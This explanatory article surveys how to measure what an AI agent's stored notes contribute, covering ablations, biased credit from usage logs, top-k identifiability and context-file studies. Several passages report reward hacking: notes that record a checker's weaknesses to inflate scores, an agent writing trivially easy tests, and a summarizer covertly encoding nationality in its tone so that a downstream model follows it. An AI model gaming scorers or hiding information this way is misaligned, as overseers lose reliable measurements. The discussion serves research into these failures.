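# How to measure what an AI agent's stored notes contribute

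## What agent-written memory is and what its value means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many turns. In each turn, it runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result and picks the next action. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed between tasks, so an agent loses what it learned in one task unless it writes it down. Many agents now keep agent-written memory, which is text that an agent stores during or after one task and can read in later tasks. Each entry is called a note, and the collection is called a store.

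*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a debugging assistant without memory that relearns the layout of the codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Stored notes should prevent this, but a note can be wrong, or it can be correct and make no difference. Because notes of either kind can look sensible, it is hard to tell by reading them whether they help. Finding out requires measuring their contribution, and to do that we must first define what they are supposed to add.

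### From writing a note to reading it

The memory loop has four steps. First, the agent attempts a task. The attempt, called an episode, leaves a trajectory, which is a record of the agent's actions and what the environment returned, sometimes with a score. Second, a model writes notes from the trajectory. Third, before a later task, the system selects which notes the agent will see. The simplest systems select all of them, while others search for the notes that best match the new task, which is called retrieval. Fourth, the selected notes go into the agent's prompt, and the agent attempts the new task with them in view, starting the next trajectory.

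Du writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The agent's policy π picks an action from the current input x, what the reading function R retrieves from the memory M, and the agent's goals g. The function U builds the new memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's feedback o and any reward r. U may merge, shorten or delete entries as well as add them. The agent's actions affect what it writes to M, which in turn affects its later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for a long time.

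In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes code to operate nine apps and ends every task by calling a function named complete_task. After a batch of training tasks, the underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B, read its own trajectories and whether each task had passed. It then wrote a rule that every call to complete_task must supply an answer, in the form of "a concrete, non-empty string literal". The memory system, ACE, puts its whole store into the prompt without selecting among notes, so the agent saw the rule on every later task and tended to follow it. But many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. The model gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with rules of this kind in the prompt, against 37.5% without them, and the group of notes that contained such rules lowered success more than any other group. The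 model also tagged its notes after each episode, and it tagged this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful.

Stores come in several forms. Reflections are critiques that an agent writes of its own attempts, as in Reflexion (2023). A playbook is a store of lessons that goes into the prompt, usually as a whole. ACE adds to its playbook lesson by lesson, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites the entire document after each batch of tasks. Retrieved lessons stay outside the prompt until a search brings in the most relevant few, as in ReasoningBank, which draws lessons from both failures and successes. A skill library holds procedures that the agent can run. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores each verified routine as JavaScript under a plain-language description. The form affects how the notes' contribution can be measured, because a playbook exposes every later task to every note,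 while a retrieval system adds a different small set of notes to the prompt for each task.

### Value as a difference

Write y(x, S) for the score, between 0 and 1, that an agent earns on task x with the notes S in its prompt. The expected success with those notes is V(S) = E[y(x, S)], an average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's own behaviour. With no notes it is V(∅). Pham and colleagues use this notation and count a playbook as helpful only when V(S) > V(∅), which suggests the natural definition: the value of the notes is

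V(S) − V(∅).

The value of an agent's notes is its score on a set of tasks with the notes minus its score on the same tasks without them. This value can be negative. In one ACE run, the agent scored 69.6 points lower with the playbook than without it. The value of a single note n, added to a set of other notes S, is V(S ∪ {n}) − V(S), so it depends on which other notes are in S. Two notes with the same content may each add nothing when the other is present, even though removing both would lower the score.

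V depends on three choices that the symbol doesn't show: the reader, the set of tasks, and the scorer. The reader is the model that uses the note, while the writer is the model that produced it. The scorer is whatever assigns the score, such as unit tests, a reward function, a model acting as judge, or a person. Suppose an agent totals invoices from exported spreadsheets, and its store holds one note, "The export tool writes dates with the day first, so convert them before filtering by month." The example and all its numbers are invented.

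| Reader | Tasks | Scorer | Without the note | With the note | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Exports from the same tool | Comparison of totals with the ledger | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Large model | Exports from the same tool | Comparison of totals with the ledger | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Small model | Exports from a tool that writes the month first | Comparison of totals with the ledger | 50 | 35 | −15 |
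| Small model | Exports from the same tool | A model that grades the written explanation | 60 | 90 | +30 |

The note's text is the same in all four rows of the table. The large model reads a few rows of the file before it filters and works out the date format without help, so the note adds nothing. On the other tool's files, the note is false and causes errors. In the last row of the table, the judge gives marks for any mention of date conversion, even if the total is wrong, and ten of the thirty points don't reflect any additional correct totals.

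Published gains vary in much the same way. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, ReasoningBank originally raised success from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini-2.5-Pro. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the method with GPT-5-mini in a stronger agent that already scored 54.8% without memory. The gain shrank to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model that reads the notes, because the surrounding program also changed, the original figures cover only a subset of the tasks, and the new model wrote its own notes as well as reading them. Still, it shows that a gain reported for one agent is a poor guide to what another will gain.

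In most systems the same model writes and reads the notes, so it is easy to credit the notes with something the reader did. Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning (training that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it) to teach a writer model to add, update and delete entries. It also trains the reader model, which filters those entries and answers questions from them. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes the writer in that design as "confounded with the learned reader", because either model may be responsible if the answers improve. The method in that paper trains only the writer and holds the reader fixed while computing rewards.

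Scoring is hardest when no correct answers are available and the agent has to grade itself. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) study agents that store such a grade with each remembered episode. They write r for the stored grade, U for the episode's true utility and b = r − U for the bias. If b tends to be positive for wrong episodes, and the agent relies most on the episodes with the highest grades, it will reuse the mistakes it has most overrated. A store can then look excellent when r is used as the score y, even if it has no value when U is used instead.

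### Why a rising score does not establish value

The usual evidence for a memory system is a curve showing that the agent's score rises as it works through a stream of tasks and its store of notes grows. This curve compares the agent's performance late in the stream with its performance early on. The value of the notes is the difference between the agent's performance with and without them at the same point in the stream, which can be very different from the improvement along the curve.

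One reason is that the model may have been in training meanwhile. Let V₀ stand for the model at the start and V₁ for the model after further training, with S the store it has built up by then. The observed rise splits into two parts:

V₁(S) − V₀(∅) = [V₁(S) − V₁(∅)] + [V₁(∅) − V₀(∅)]

Only the first bracket is the value of the notes. If the score rises from 40 to 60, and the trained model scores V₁(∅) = 58 with an empty store, the notes added 2 points and training added 18. The curve doesn't show this split because it doesn't include V₁(∅).

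The tasks may also have changed. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plot, the pass rate of the agent with no memory starts at about 75% and falls below 40% after roughly the 150th task, apparently because the benchmark builders put simpler tasks first. On such a sequence, the pass rate of an agent with memory would fall even if its notes helped. If the tasks came in reverse order, the pass rate would rise even for an agent without notes.

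A no-memory baseline on the same tasks removes that problem, but task order also affects which notes the agent writes. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points turned into a loss of 4.5 points. They suspect that vague task and environment descriptions are part of the cause, since some notes recommended programming interfaces that a browser-only agent could not use. Clearer prompts and extra feedback at the writing step removed 31% of the degradation, leaving most of it unexplained. These results come from a single preprint, mostly with GPT-5-mini, and the runs are noisy. On the 180 GitLab tasks in WebArena, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank, so a single rising curve could be luck.

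The third possibility is that the notes describe the scorer. Suppose, in another invented example, that a note records that the checker looks only for the word DONE on the last line of the output. The note raises the score, so V(S) − V(∅) is positive under that scorer, and removing the notes would lower the score and seem to confirm their worth. This is score inflation, a rise in the measured score without a matching rise in the performance it is meant to measure, and exposing it takes a different scorer. The worry has some empirical basis. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports agents exploiting shortcuts from their accumulated memory, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 11 models for the same effect.

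### Notes that reach into another episode's reward

This matters more when the agent is still learning. Developers often treat training episodes as separate, so that each episode's reward adjusts only the actions taken in that episode. But if notes persist between episodes, one episode can change the reward of another. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and notes that the tests in this repository compare only the first ten rows of output. Writing the note earns no reward in that episode. In a later episode, the agent reads the note, handles ten rows correctly, ignores the rest and collects full reward. Training then strengthens the habit of acting on such notes, although no reward passes back to the episode in which the note was written.

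Some methods deliberately reward the writing of memory based on later outcomes. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a memory-writing session receives the average outcome of the question-answering sessions that follow, plus a smaller term for valid tool calls. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats rewards that span episodes as a strength because they give explicit credit to the memories that deserve to persist. This is reasonable if the later scores are trustworthy, but otherwise it rewards the model for inflating them.

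The writer may have an incentive to influence later episodes even where no reward passes back from them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study changes in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes, as when a news recommender improves its click predictions by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. To test whether learners exploit such shifts, they had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with training that counted only the current reward. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next by a full point. Simple policy-gradient learners defected, as intended. Agents often cooperated after the addition of population-based training, an outer loop that repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. Q-learning, which estimates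 the value of each action from past rewards, settled into cooperation in three of five runs without an outer loop, because an agent that cooperated on one move had usually cooperated on the move before, so its current reward included the earlier move's bonus.

Krueger and colleagues did not study agents' notes, so applying their work here is inference. The agent writes the store, which then becomes part of the next episode's input, and this fits the definition. The outer loop corresponds to developers' familiar practice of keeping whichever training run or store scores best after many episodes. The Q-learning failure could also occur with notes. An agent that habitually writes score-raising notes will mostly write them in episodes where earlier notes have already raised its score, and a learner could credit the habit for that reward.

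In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this kind of incentive within an episode. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions for the sum of present and future rewards. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval term, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without using what actually happened afterwards. The agent still learns to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. When trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests. The method does not address cheating that takes a single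 step, and it can reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems.

Applying MONA to notes would mean rewarding a note for how useful an overseer expects it to be on reading it, and never for the scores that follow. This is again an inference, since the MONA experiments involve no store that outlasts an episode. V(S) − V(∅) is an outcome, so a developer who uses it to reward the writer restores the incentive that MONA removes, even if the reader is held fixed. In another of the MONA experiments, an agent summarized loan applications, without mentioning nationality, for a later step that decided on the loan. When approval of the summary was based on scoring the decision a frozen model made from it, the agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed. A fixed reader shows which half of the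 system earned the reward, but the writer can still gain by putting into its notes whatever raises that reader's score.

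## Why usage logs cannot show what a note is worth

A system that retrieves notes can easily log which notes the agent saw in each episode and whether the episode succeeded. Many systems try to learn the value of each note from this log. They raise a note's score when a task that used it succeeds, lower it when the task fails, and favour high-scoring notes in later retrievals. *MemRL* (2026), for example, keeps a number Q for every stored memory. After an episode with reward r, it updates Q for each memory in the prompt:

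Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far Q moves toward the latest reward, r. Every note in the prompt receives the same r, including any the agent ignored.

In *MemRL*, the resulting Q-values correlate with success rates at r = 0.861, and success rises from 21.5% in the lowest band of Q to 88.1% in the highest. But the same pattern would appear if the high-Q memories did nothing and the search tended to retrieve them on easy tasks. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) also scores each memory by the mean reward that follows its retrieval. Its limitations section states that this is not causal attribution, because memories retrieved together share one outcome.

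### What a note's average return contains

The gap between prediction and contribution has a simple algebraic form, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, set out. The observational value of a note, μ, is the average reward over the episodes in which the system happened to retrieve it. The interventional values come from controlling the prompt instead. Let v¹ be the expected reward when we force the note into the prompt and v⁰ the expected reward when we keep it out, with the task distribution and the other notes held fixed. The note's marginal contribution is θ = v¹ − v⁰, which is the value of a single note as defined earlier. The attribution bias is a = μ − v¹. Substituting gives

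μ = v⁰ + θ + a

So the average return is the sum of what the agent would have earned without the note, what the note added, and an error that depends on when the system retrieves the note and what else it retrieves with it.

Suppose the note about dates adds nothing for the large model (θ = 0), so the invoice agent succeeds on 70% of all its tasks with or without it. Retrieval brings up the note mainly for short exports, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time. The log therefore gives μ = 0.9, the sum of a baseline of 0.7, a contribution of 0 and a bias of 0.2.

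Collecting more data doesn't help. If Q̂ is the average reward over n independent retrievals, and σ² is the variance of those rewards, Yang and colleagues show that its expected squared error as an estimate of θ is

(v⁰ + a)² + σ²/n

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. In the invoice example, σ² is 0.09, so the last term falls from 0.01 after nine retrievals to 0.0001 after nine hundred, while the other term stays at 0.81. More retrievals therefore make the worthless note's score vary less around 0.9, without moving it closer to the note's true value.

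Subtracting the baseline would help, but the note would still get 0.2 of undeserved credit. Yang and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap, where a note's marginal contribution is zero or negative (θ ≤ 0) but its average return exceeds the baseline (θ + a > 0). It is a trap because the high score makes the system retrieve the note more often, and if those episodes also tend to succeed for other reasons, the score stays high.

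Deliberately retrieving notes that the system has seldom tried can increase the credit given to noise. Yang and colleagues tested such exploration on the operating-system tasks of LifelongAgentBench, which they ran with DS-V4-flash in their main experiments. They made 10% of the initial memory pool noise and counted how often the noisy entries gained credit over ten rounds. Under MemRL, these entries received an average of 3.7 positive updates. Adding an exploration bonus raised the average to 7.2, while success in the last round fell from 79.2% to 78.4%. Their own method, which keeps at most four representative memories per task, lowered the average to 2.4 and reached 82.0% success. They report no error bars for the success rates, and the test counts credit given to planted noise without measuring the entries' marginal contributions. Their method still learns from the shared reward, and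 they acknowledge that it does not fully resolve causal credit.

Another approach is to ask a model to divide the credit. In *CoEvo-Mem* (2026), a model reads each retrieved memory along with the query, the agent's trace and the final reward, and returns a score between 0 and 1. This avoids giving every note the same credit, but the score is the model's judgement rather than a measurement. Such judgements can be badly wrong. The agent that Pham and colleagues studied, for example, kept tagging its harmful rule as helpful. *MemQ* (2026) passes credit back to the earlier memories that the agent had in view when it wrote a useful one. That seems right in principle, since a note can help by improving a later note, but if the original credit is biased, passing it back spreads the bias. *MemQ* reports better performance on held-out tasks, so a score of this kind can be useful for choosing what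 to retrieve even if it doesn't measure what each note contributes.

### Notes that always appear together

In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) examines how misleading usage logs can be, using simulations in which the true usefulness of every note is known. His score, Memory Worth, needs two counters per note, one for successes and one for failures. He proves that under certain assumptions the score converges to the probability of success given that the system retrieved the note, and he says explicitly that this is an association.

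The basic simulation has 100 notes with true utilities between 0 and 1. In each episode, the agent retrieves eight of them at random and succeeds with a probability equal to their average utility, plus some noise. After 10,000 episodes, the ranking of notes by Memory Worth correlates at 0.89 with the true ranking. So the counters work rather well when retrieval is random.

Simsek then has the system always retrieve two notes together, one with a utility of 0.90 and the other with a utility of 0.05. Both end up with a score of about 0.49. This is expected if success still depends on the average utility of the eight notes, since the other six average about 0.5 and (0.90 + 0.05 + 6 × 0.5)/8 is 0.494. When 10% of episodes retrieve the useful note without the other, the scores are 0.496 and 0.490. They begin to differ meaningfully only when that share reaches about 30%, a figure that Simsek warns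 is specific to his simulator.

Even then, by the same arithmetic, the two scores should differ by less than 0.02 at 30%, although the utilities differ by 0.85. When the useful note always appears without its companion, its score reaches only 0.546. Simsek expects the score to approach 0.90 with more episodes, but this looks mistaken because seven other notes always dilute the note's effect, and the average comes to 0.55. The score can rank notes correctly and still be far from their true utilities.

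Task difficulty can also reverse the ranking of notes. In another simulation, 30 specialist notes have a high utility of 0.85, but the system retrieves them only for hard tasks, which have a base success rate of 28%, compared with 78% for easy ones. The correlation between score and true utility falls to −0.33. Counting only the hard tasks raises it to +0.14, still far below 0.89. This failure is unfortunate because a note about a rare and difficult problem may be well worth keeping.

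Simsek also tested real text, using a standard embedding model to retrieve from 20 sentences. A sentence on reversing a Python list and one on general list methods both scored 0.77, even though the second doesn't help with reversal, because the search treated them as similar and tended to retrieve both. Scores did fall for outdated notes. Facts about Czechoslovakia dropped from about 0.97 to 0.17 once the questions concerned the period after its dissolution. No language model did the tasks in this test, and an episode counted as a success if the retrieved text contained the right keywords.

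### Retrieving the same number of notes every time

Random retrieval removes the problems of difficulty and company, but not the problem caused by retrieving a fixed number of notes, k, for every task, as most systems do. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that a log from such a system cannot determine the value of any note, however many episodes it covers.

In the simplest case, each note adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, whatever else is in the prompt. The expected success rate is then the baseline (the success rate with no notes) plus the values of the retrieved notes. Suppose a store holds four notes and the agent sees each possible pair. The table gives three sets of assumed values for the baseline and notes 1 to 4.

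| Notes in the prompt | Baseline 0.2; values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0 | Baseline 0; values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 | Baseline 1; values −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the baseline is 0.2, meaning the agent succeeds 20% of the time without notes, then three of the notes help and note 4 has no effect. If the baseline is 0, the agent always fails without notes and all four help. If the baseline is 1, the agent always succeeds without notes and all four hurt. All three baselines predict the same success rate for every pair of notes, so we can't determine which is correct from paired episodes, however many we collect.

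In general, adding any amount s to the value of every note and subtracting k × s from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, because each episode contains exactly k notes. Standard fitting methods such as least squares still return a number for each note. As Behnam points out, nothing in their output shows that the method, rather than the data, determined that number.

The theorem assumes only that every episode retrieves exactly k notes and that expected success depends on the task and the set of retrieved notes alone. It still holds when notes interact, in which case Behnam defines a note's value as its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the notes could be added. If each outcome is either success or failure, and success is never certain or impossible, no estimator will converge on the true value as the log grows.

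Retrieving a different number of notes resolves the ambiguity. If the agent sees only note 1, the three columns of the table predict success rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, so enough such episodes would rule out at least two of the columns. Running the agent with no notes would do the same, since it measures the baseline directly. Behnam considers only episodes with at least one note, but the no-note case follows from the same equations. If notes can interact in groups of up to d, determining all the individual and joint effects requires retrievals of at least d + 1 different sizes.

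A fixed-size log still determines the differences between notes' values when the notes contribute independently and retrieval varies enough to separate them. In every column of the table, for example, note 3 is worth 0.3 more than note 4. This fits Simsek's basic simulation, which always retrieved eight notes and recovered the ranking but not the true utilities. A ranking helps decide which notes to drop when the store is full, but it doesn't show whether even the best note is worth having. If pairs of notes can have joint effects, Behnam's equations generally leave even the differences between Shapley values undetermined.

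Usage logs are even less informative for a playbook. If every note is in the prompt every time, all the notes have the same usage history, so the logs can't be used to tell them apart. Comparing episodes from before and after a note was added doesn't isolate its effect, because the difference also reflects whatever else changed in the meantime, including the tasks.

### What a more informative log costs

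Behnam checked how common the problem is in 14 benchmarks, across 55 configurations. The check needed only the retrieved sets, not the outcomes, because whether a log determines a value depends only on how often the system retrieved each item and each combination of items. No configuration determined the value of any item, because within each question, document or other context, every episode retrieved the same number of items. Twelve of the benchmarks also give each question, document or conversation its own private store. If a question has ten passages of its own and the benchmark asks it once, the log can determine at most one of the ten values, even if retrieval sizes vary.

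These benchmarks mostly test question answering, and their stores hold passages and dialogue turns, not notes an agent wrote. The audit therefore shows that the usual way of testing retrieval produces uninformative logs. It doesn't measure how many deployed agents have this problem, although any agent that always retrieves the top five notes has it.

Behnam's method, LEDGER, first reports which values the log determines and gives no number for the rest. It then changes retrieval so that later logs determine more of them. All questions share one store, the number of retrieved items varies, and about 40% of each retrieval goes to the least-used items among the 20 most relevant. Including less-used items is necessary because varying the number is not enough. If a system retrieves the top three items for a question one time and the top five another time, the larger set always contains the smaller,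 and a similar ambiguity can remain. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each draw on two supporting passages, LEDGER determined 79.7% of the values, compared with 0.1% for ordinary retrieval with varied sizes.

The change lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on 1,600 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.2. Behnam had registered in advance the claim that it would have almost no effect on accuracy, and he withdrew that claim. Most of the loss came from questions for which ordinary retrieval had already found both supporting passages, because LEDGER sometimes pushed one of them out. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on those questions and did not change significantly on the rest. A rule that chose items at random from the whole store in 30% of episodes determined 98.9% of the values but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points.

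Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points but determined only 32% of the values in a test on two conversations, against 19% for ordinary retrieval. On LongMemEval, a benchmark built from chat histories, accuracy did not change significantly. However, these comparisons leave out the accuracy lost when questions move from private stores to a shared one. On LongMemEval, that loss was 15.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reader in the main experiments, and about 20 points with two newer Gemini models. An agent whose tasks already share a store would not incur this loss, but a benchmark designer who combined private stores to get informative logs might.

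LEDGER merges items that the system always retrieves together into a single unit and estimates their combined value, because the log has no data that could separate their individual values. In a smaller HotpotQA run, merging reduced 992 items to 869 units and raised the share with determined values from 81.5% to 99.2%. Part of this improvement comes from counting each merged group as one unit, since the items in it still have no individual values. Merging also doesn't take content into account, so two unrelated notes are merged if they are always retrieved together. For Simsek's pair, it would give one total for the useful note and the useless one.

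The case against simple averages is easy to overstate. On synthetic logs with known values, Behnam found that average reward correlated at 0.72 with the true values, against 0.89 for LEDGER, counting only the items LEDGER scored. When he used the scores to decide which 30% of a store to keep, average reward did slightly better than both LEDGER and the true values, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise. He did not complete the planned test of retention on real data, and all of these results come from a single preprint.

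LEDGER can establish that only one value for a note fits the log, but that value may not be the note's causal effect. If retrieval brings up a note mainly for easy tasks, the value will include the ease of those tasks. Behnam says that, on real logs, his estimates describe the association between retrieval and outcome. Adding task features to the model can remove only the part of the bias that those features explain. Removing all of it requires comparisons in which only the note differs. *MemCredit* (2026) makes such comparisons for web agents. At a given step, it compares the quality of the agent's decision with and without one memory, holding the model, environment state and reference context fixed, and then trains a small model to predict the difference. However, its scores measure the quality of single decisions, and a better decision at one step may not change whether the agent completes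 the task.

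## Experiments that remove or replace the notes

The most direct way to measure V(S) − V(∅) is an ablation, a comparison that removes one component and holds everything else fixed. Usage logs usually lack episodes without notes, and an ablation supplies them. Most of the work is making sure that only the notes differ.

### What the runs must share

The runs with and without notes need to use the same tasks, model, settings, budget and scorer. The store of notes should also be frozen, so that the agent can read from it but not write to it. If the agent kept writing during the test, the store would change slightly from task to task, and the result wouldn't measure the effect of any single version.

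*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests a memory of corrected mistakes. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small edits to it, each from a copy of the same state. A checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker, scores each edit, and the system stores those that improve the result. In the paper's example, a database query meant to find people aged at least 18 selects only those over 18. The stored record holds the faulty condition, the corrected one and the requirement under which the correction applies. On a later task, the model drafts an action, and then a small trained network, the selector, either picks one record for the model to use in revising the draft or skips memory. The records, their usage statistics and the selector stay fixed during testing.

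An agent that can read files may find notes that the experimenter meant to remove. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tests instruction files that developers keep in code repositories. Khatri deletes the file from the repository in every run and puts its text into the prompt only for the runs that should have it. Khatri also removes later commits from the repository's history, because an agent could read the solution in them.

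Computation is harder to equalize, since notes change how much the agent reads and how long it works. One remedy is to have the agent without notes use extra computation in another way. Pu and colleagues had it generate five candidates and used a language model to choose one. The agent ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. With no additions, it averaged 39.0 points over four domains and used 6.0 million tokens. It averaged 37.5 points on 9.4 million tokens with the five candidates, and 57.5 points on 4.4 million tokens with the stored corrections. Extra computation of this kind therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the token counts leave out the computation used to train the selector.

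This control is rather weak because a language model chose among the candidates, whereas a checker had vetted the corrections. In another variant, the agent could test alternatives with the checker during the task but saved nothing for later. That raised the average by 7.1 points, compared with 18.5 for the full system. So access to the checker helps even without memory, which a comparison between the full system and the plain agent would not show.

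Two arms also can't separate the benefit of having past experience from the benefit of writing notes about it. That takes a third arm, in which the agent gets raw trajectories of its past attempts instead of notes. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports all three arms for a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning. The model searches a library of skills, acts with one skill in its prompt and then writes a new skill from the trajectory. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, it succeeded on 97.5% of tasks with written skills, 92.4% with raw trajectories and 80.9% with no library. Raw trajectories thus account for 11.5 points of the 16.6-point gain, and writing skills from them accounts for the other 5.1.

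Even this split is approximate, because the stores differed in size as well as form. By the 60th training step, raw trajectories had filled the library to its limit of 5,000 entries, while the standard version held 3,899 skills. The standard version also rewarded the model for writing useful skills. When the model still wrote skills but didn't receive that reward, success was 94.9%, so about half of the 5.1 points may come from the written form and half from training the model to write skills. The full system's results had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three training runs, but the ablation table has no such figure for the other versions.

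### Rescued and broken tasks

When both arms attempt the same tasks, we can compare the outcomes task by task. A task is rescued if the agent fails it without the notes and succeeds with them, and broken if the reverse happens. The net gain is the number of rescued tasks minus the number of broken ones, so a small net gain can come from a few rescued tasks or from many rescued tasks and almost as many broken ones.

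Pu and colleagues made this comparison on 120 tasks in each of five domains, with one pair of runs per task. They tested their own system and ReasoningBank, comparing each with its own runs without memory.

| Domain (120 tasks each) | Net gain, ReasoningBank | Net gain, COUNTERMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5 | +25 |
| Coding | +4 | +15 |
| Database queries | +4 | +31 |
| Formal verification | −5 | +6 |
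| Logical satisfiability | +5 | +17 |
| Total | +13 | +94 |

In formal verification, the agent must produce code that an automatic verifier can prove correct. COUNTERMEM's net gain of 6 tasks there combines 17 that went from failure to success with 11 that went from success to failure. A table of average scores would show only a rise of five points. A developer who sees the 11 new failures can read those runs and look for a harmful record. Totals across task types can also hide harm, as ReasoningBank's overall gain of 13 tasks includes a net loss of 5 in formal verification.

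However, not every broken task is evidence of harm, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with an identical prompt. Let p₀ be the chance of success on a task without the notes and p₁ the chance with them. If the two runs are independent, then

P(rescued) = (1 − p₀)p₁

P(broken) = p₀(1 − p₁)

The chance that the notes rescue a task minus the chance that they break it is p₁ − p₀, the value of the notes on that task. The net count is therefore an unbiased measure of value, while the separate counts are biased because both are above zero even when the notes do nothing. If p₀ and p₁ were both 0.9 on every task, 9% of tasks would be rescued and 9% broken, or about 11 of each in a set of 120. Pu and colleagues found that many broken tasks.

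Running the no-notes arm twice shows how many tasks change outcome by chance, and several runs per task in each arm would show which tasks the notes reliably break. With only one run per arm, McNemar's test can still check whether the net gain could be chance. If the notes made no difference, a task that changed outcome would be equally likely to change in either direction. For 17 changes in one direction and 11 in the other, the exact test gives p = 0.34, so the formal verification result could easily be chance.

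The same reasoning applies to the two totals. A net gain of 94 would be almost four standard deviations from zero even if all 600 tasks had changed outcome. ReasoningBank's net gain of 13 is much weaker evidence, because if about 100 tasks changed outcome, chance alone would produce a net change at least that large about one time in five.

### Context files for coding agents

Two controlled studies have removed context files from coding agents working on real repositories. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a document that an agent loads when it starts work on a repository. It typically describes the layout of the code, the commands that run the tests and the project's conventions. Some context files are written by developers, and others by agents, using a built-in command that tells the agent to read the repository and summarize it. The agent-written files resemble memory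 because an agent writes them for later sessions to read, but they come from reading code rather than attempting tasks. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about notes that record lessons from experience.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on two sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular repositories that have no context files of their own. CTXBench, which the paper introduces, has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, and a solution counted only if it passed every test.

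| Agent and model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, agent's file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, agent's file | CTXBench, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
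| Mean | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Files written by agents lowered mean success by about half a point on SWE-bench and two points on CTXBench, but neither change was significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). These files significantly raised the average cost of a task, by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4 points, also not significantly (p = 0.21), and added 19% to the cost. Success was about four points higher with developers' files than with agents' files, and that difference was significant (p = 0.038).

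These results don't rule out moderate effects in either direction. The standard error of each success rate on CTXBench is about four points, so the experiment could miss a true five-point change for a single agent. The eight-point drop for Claude Code with its own file could also be mostly noise.

The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but did not solve measurably more tasks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practice, Jarmak (2026) finds more generally that improvements in one layer of an agent system often fail to improve the final outcome. Counting how often an agent follows its notes therefore cannot replace measuring V(S) − V(∅).

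The agents' files seem to add little partly because they repeat documentation that the agents can already read. In a further test that left out Claude Code, Gloaguen and colleagues had the agents write their files and then deleted all other documentation from the repositories. Without it, the agents' files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that notes from past tasks could do better than these files if they record things the repository does not contain, such as a fix that failed.

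Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one section at a time from the agent-written files and reran GPT-5.2. No removal changed success significantly, but removing the testing instructions cut the average cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBench and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench. Measuring only success would have missed this section's clearest effect.

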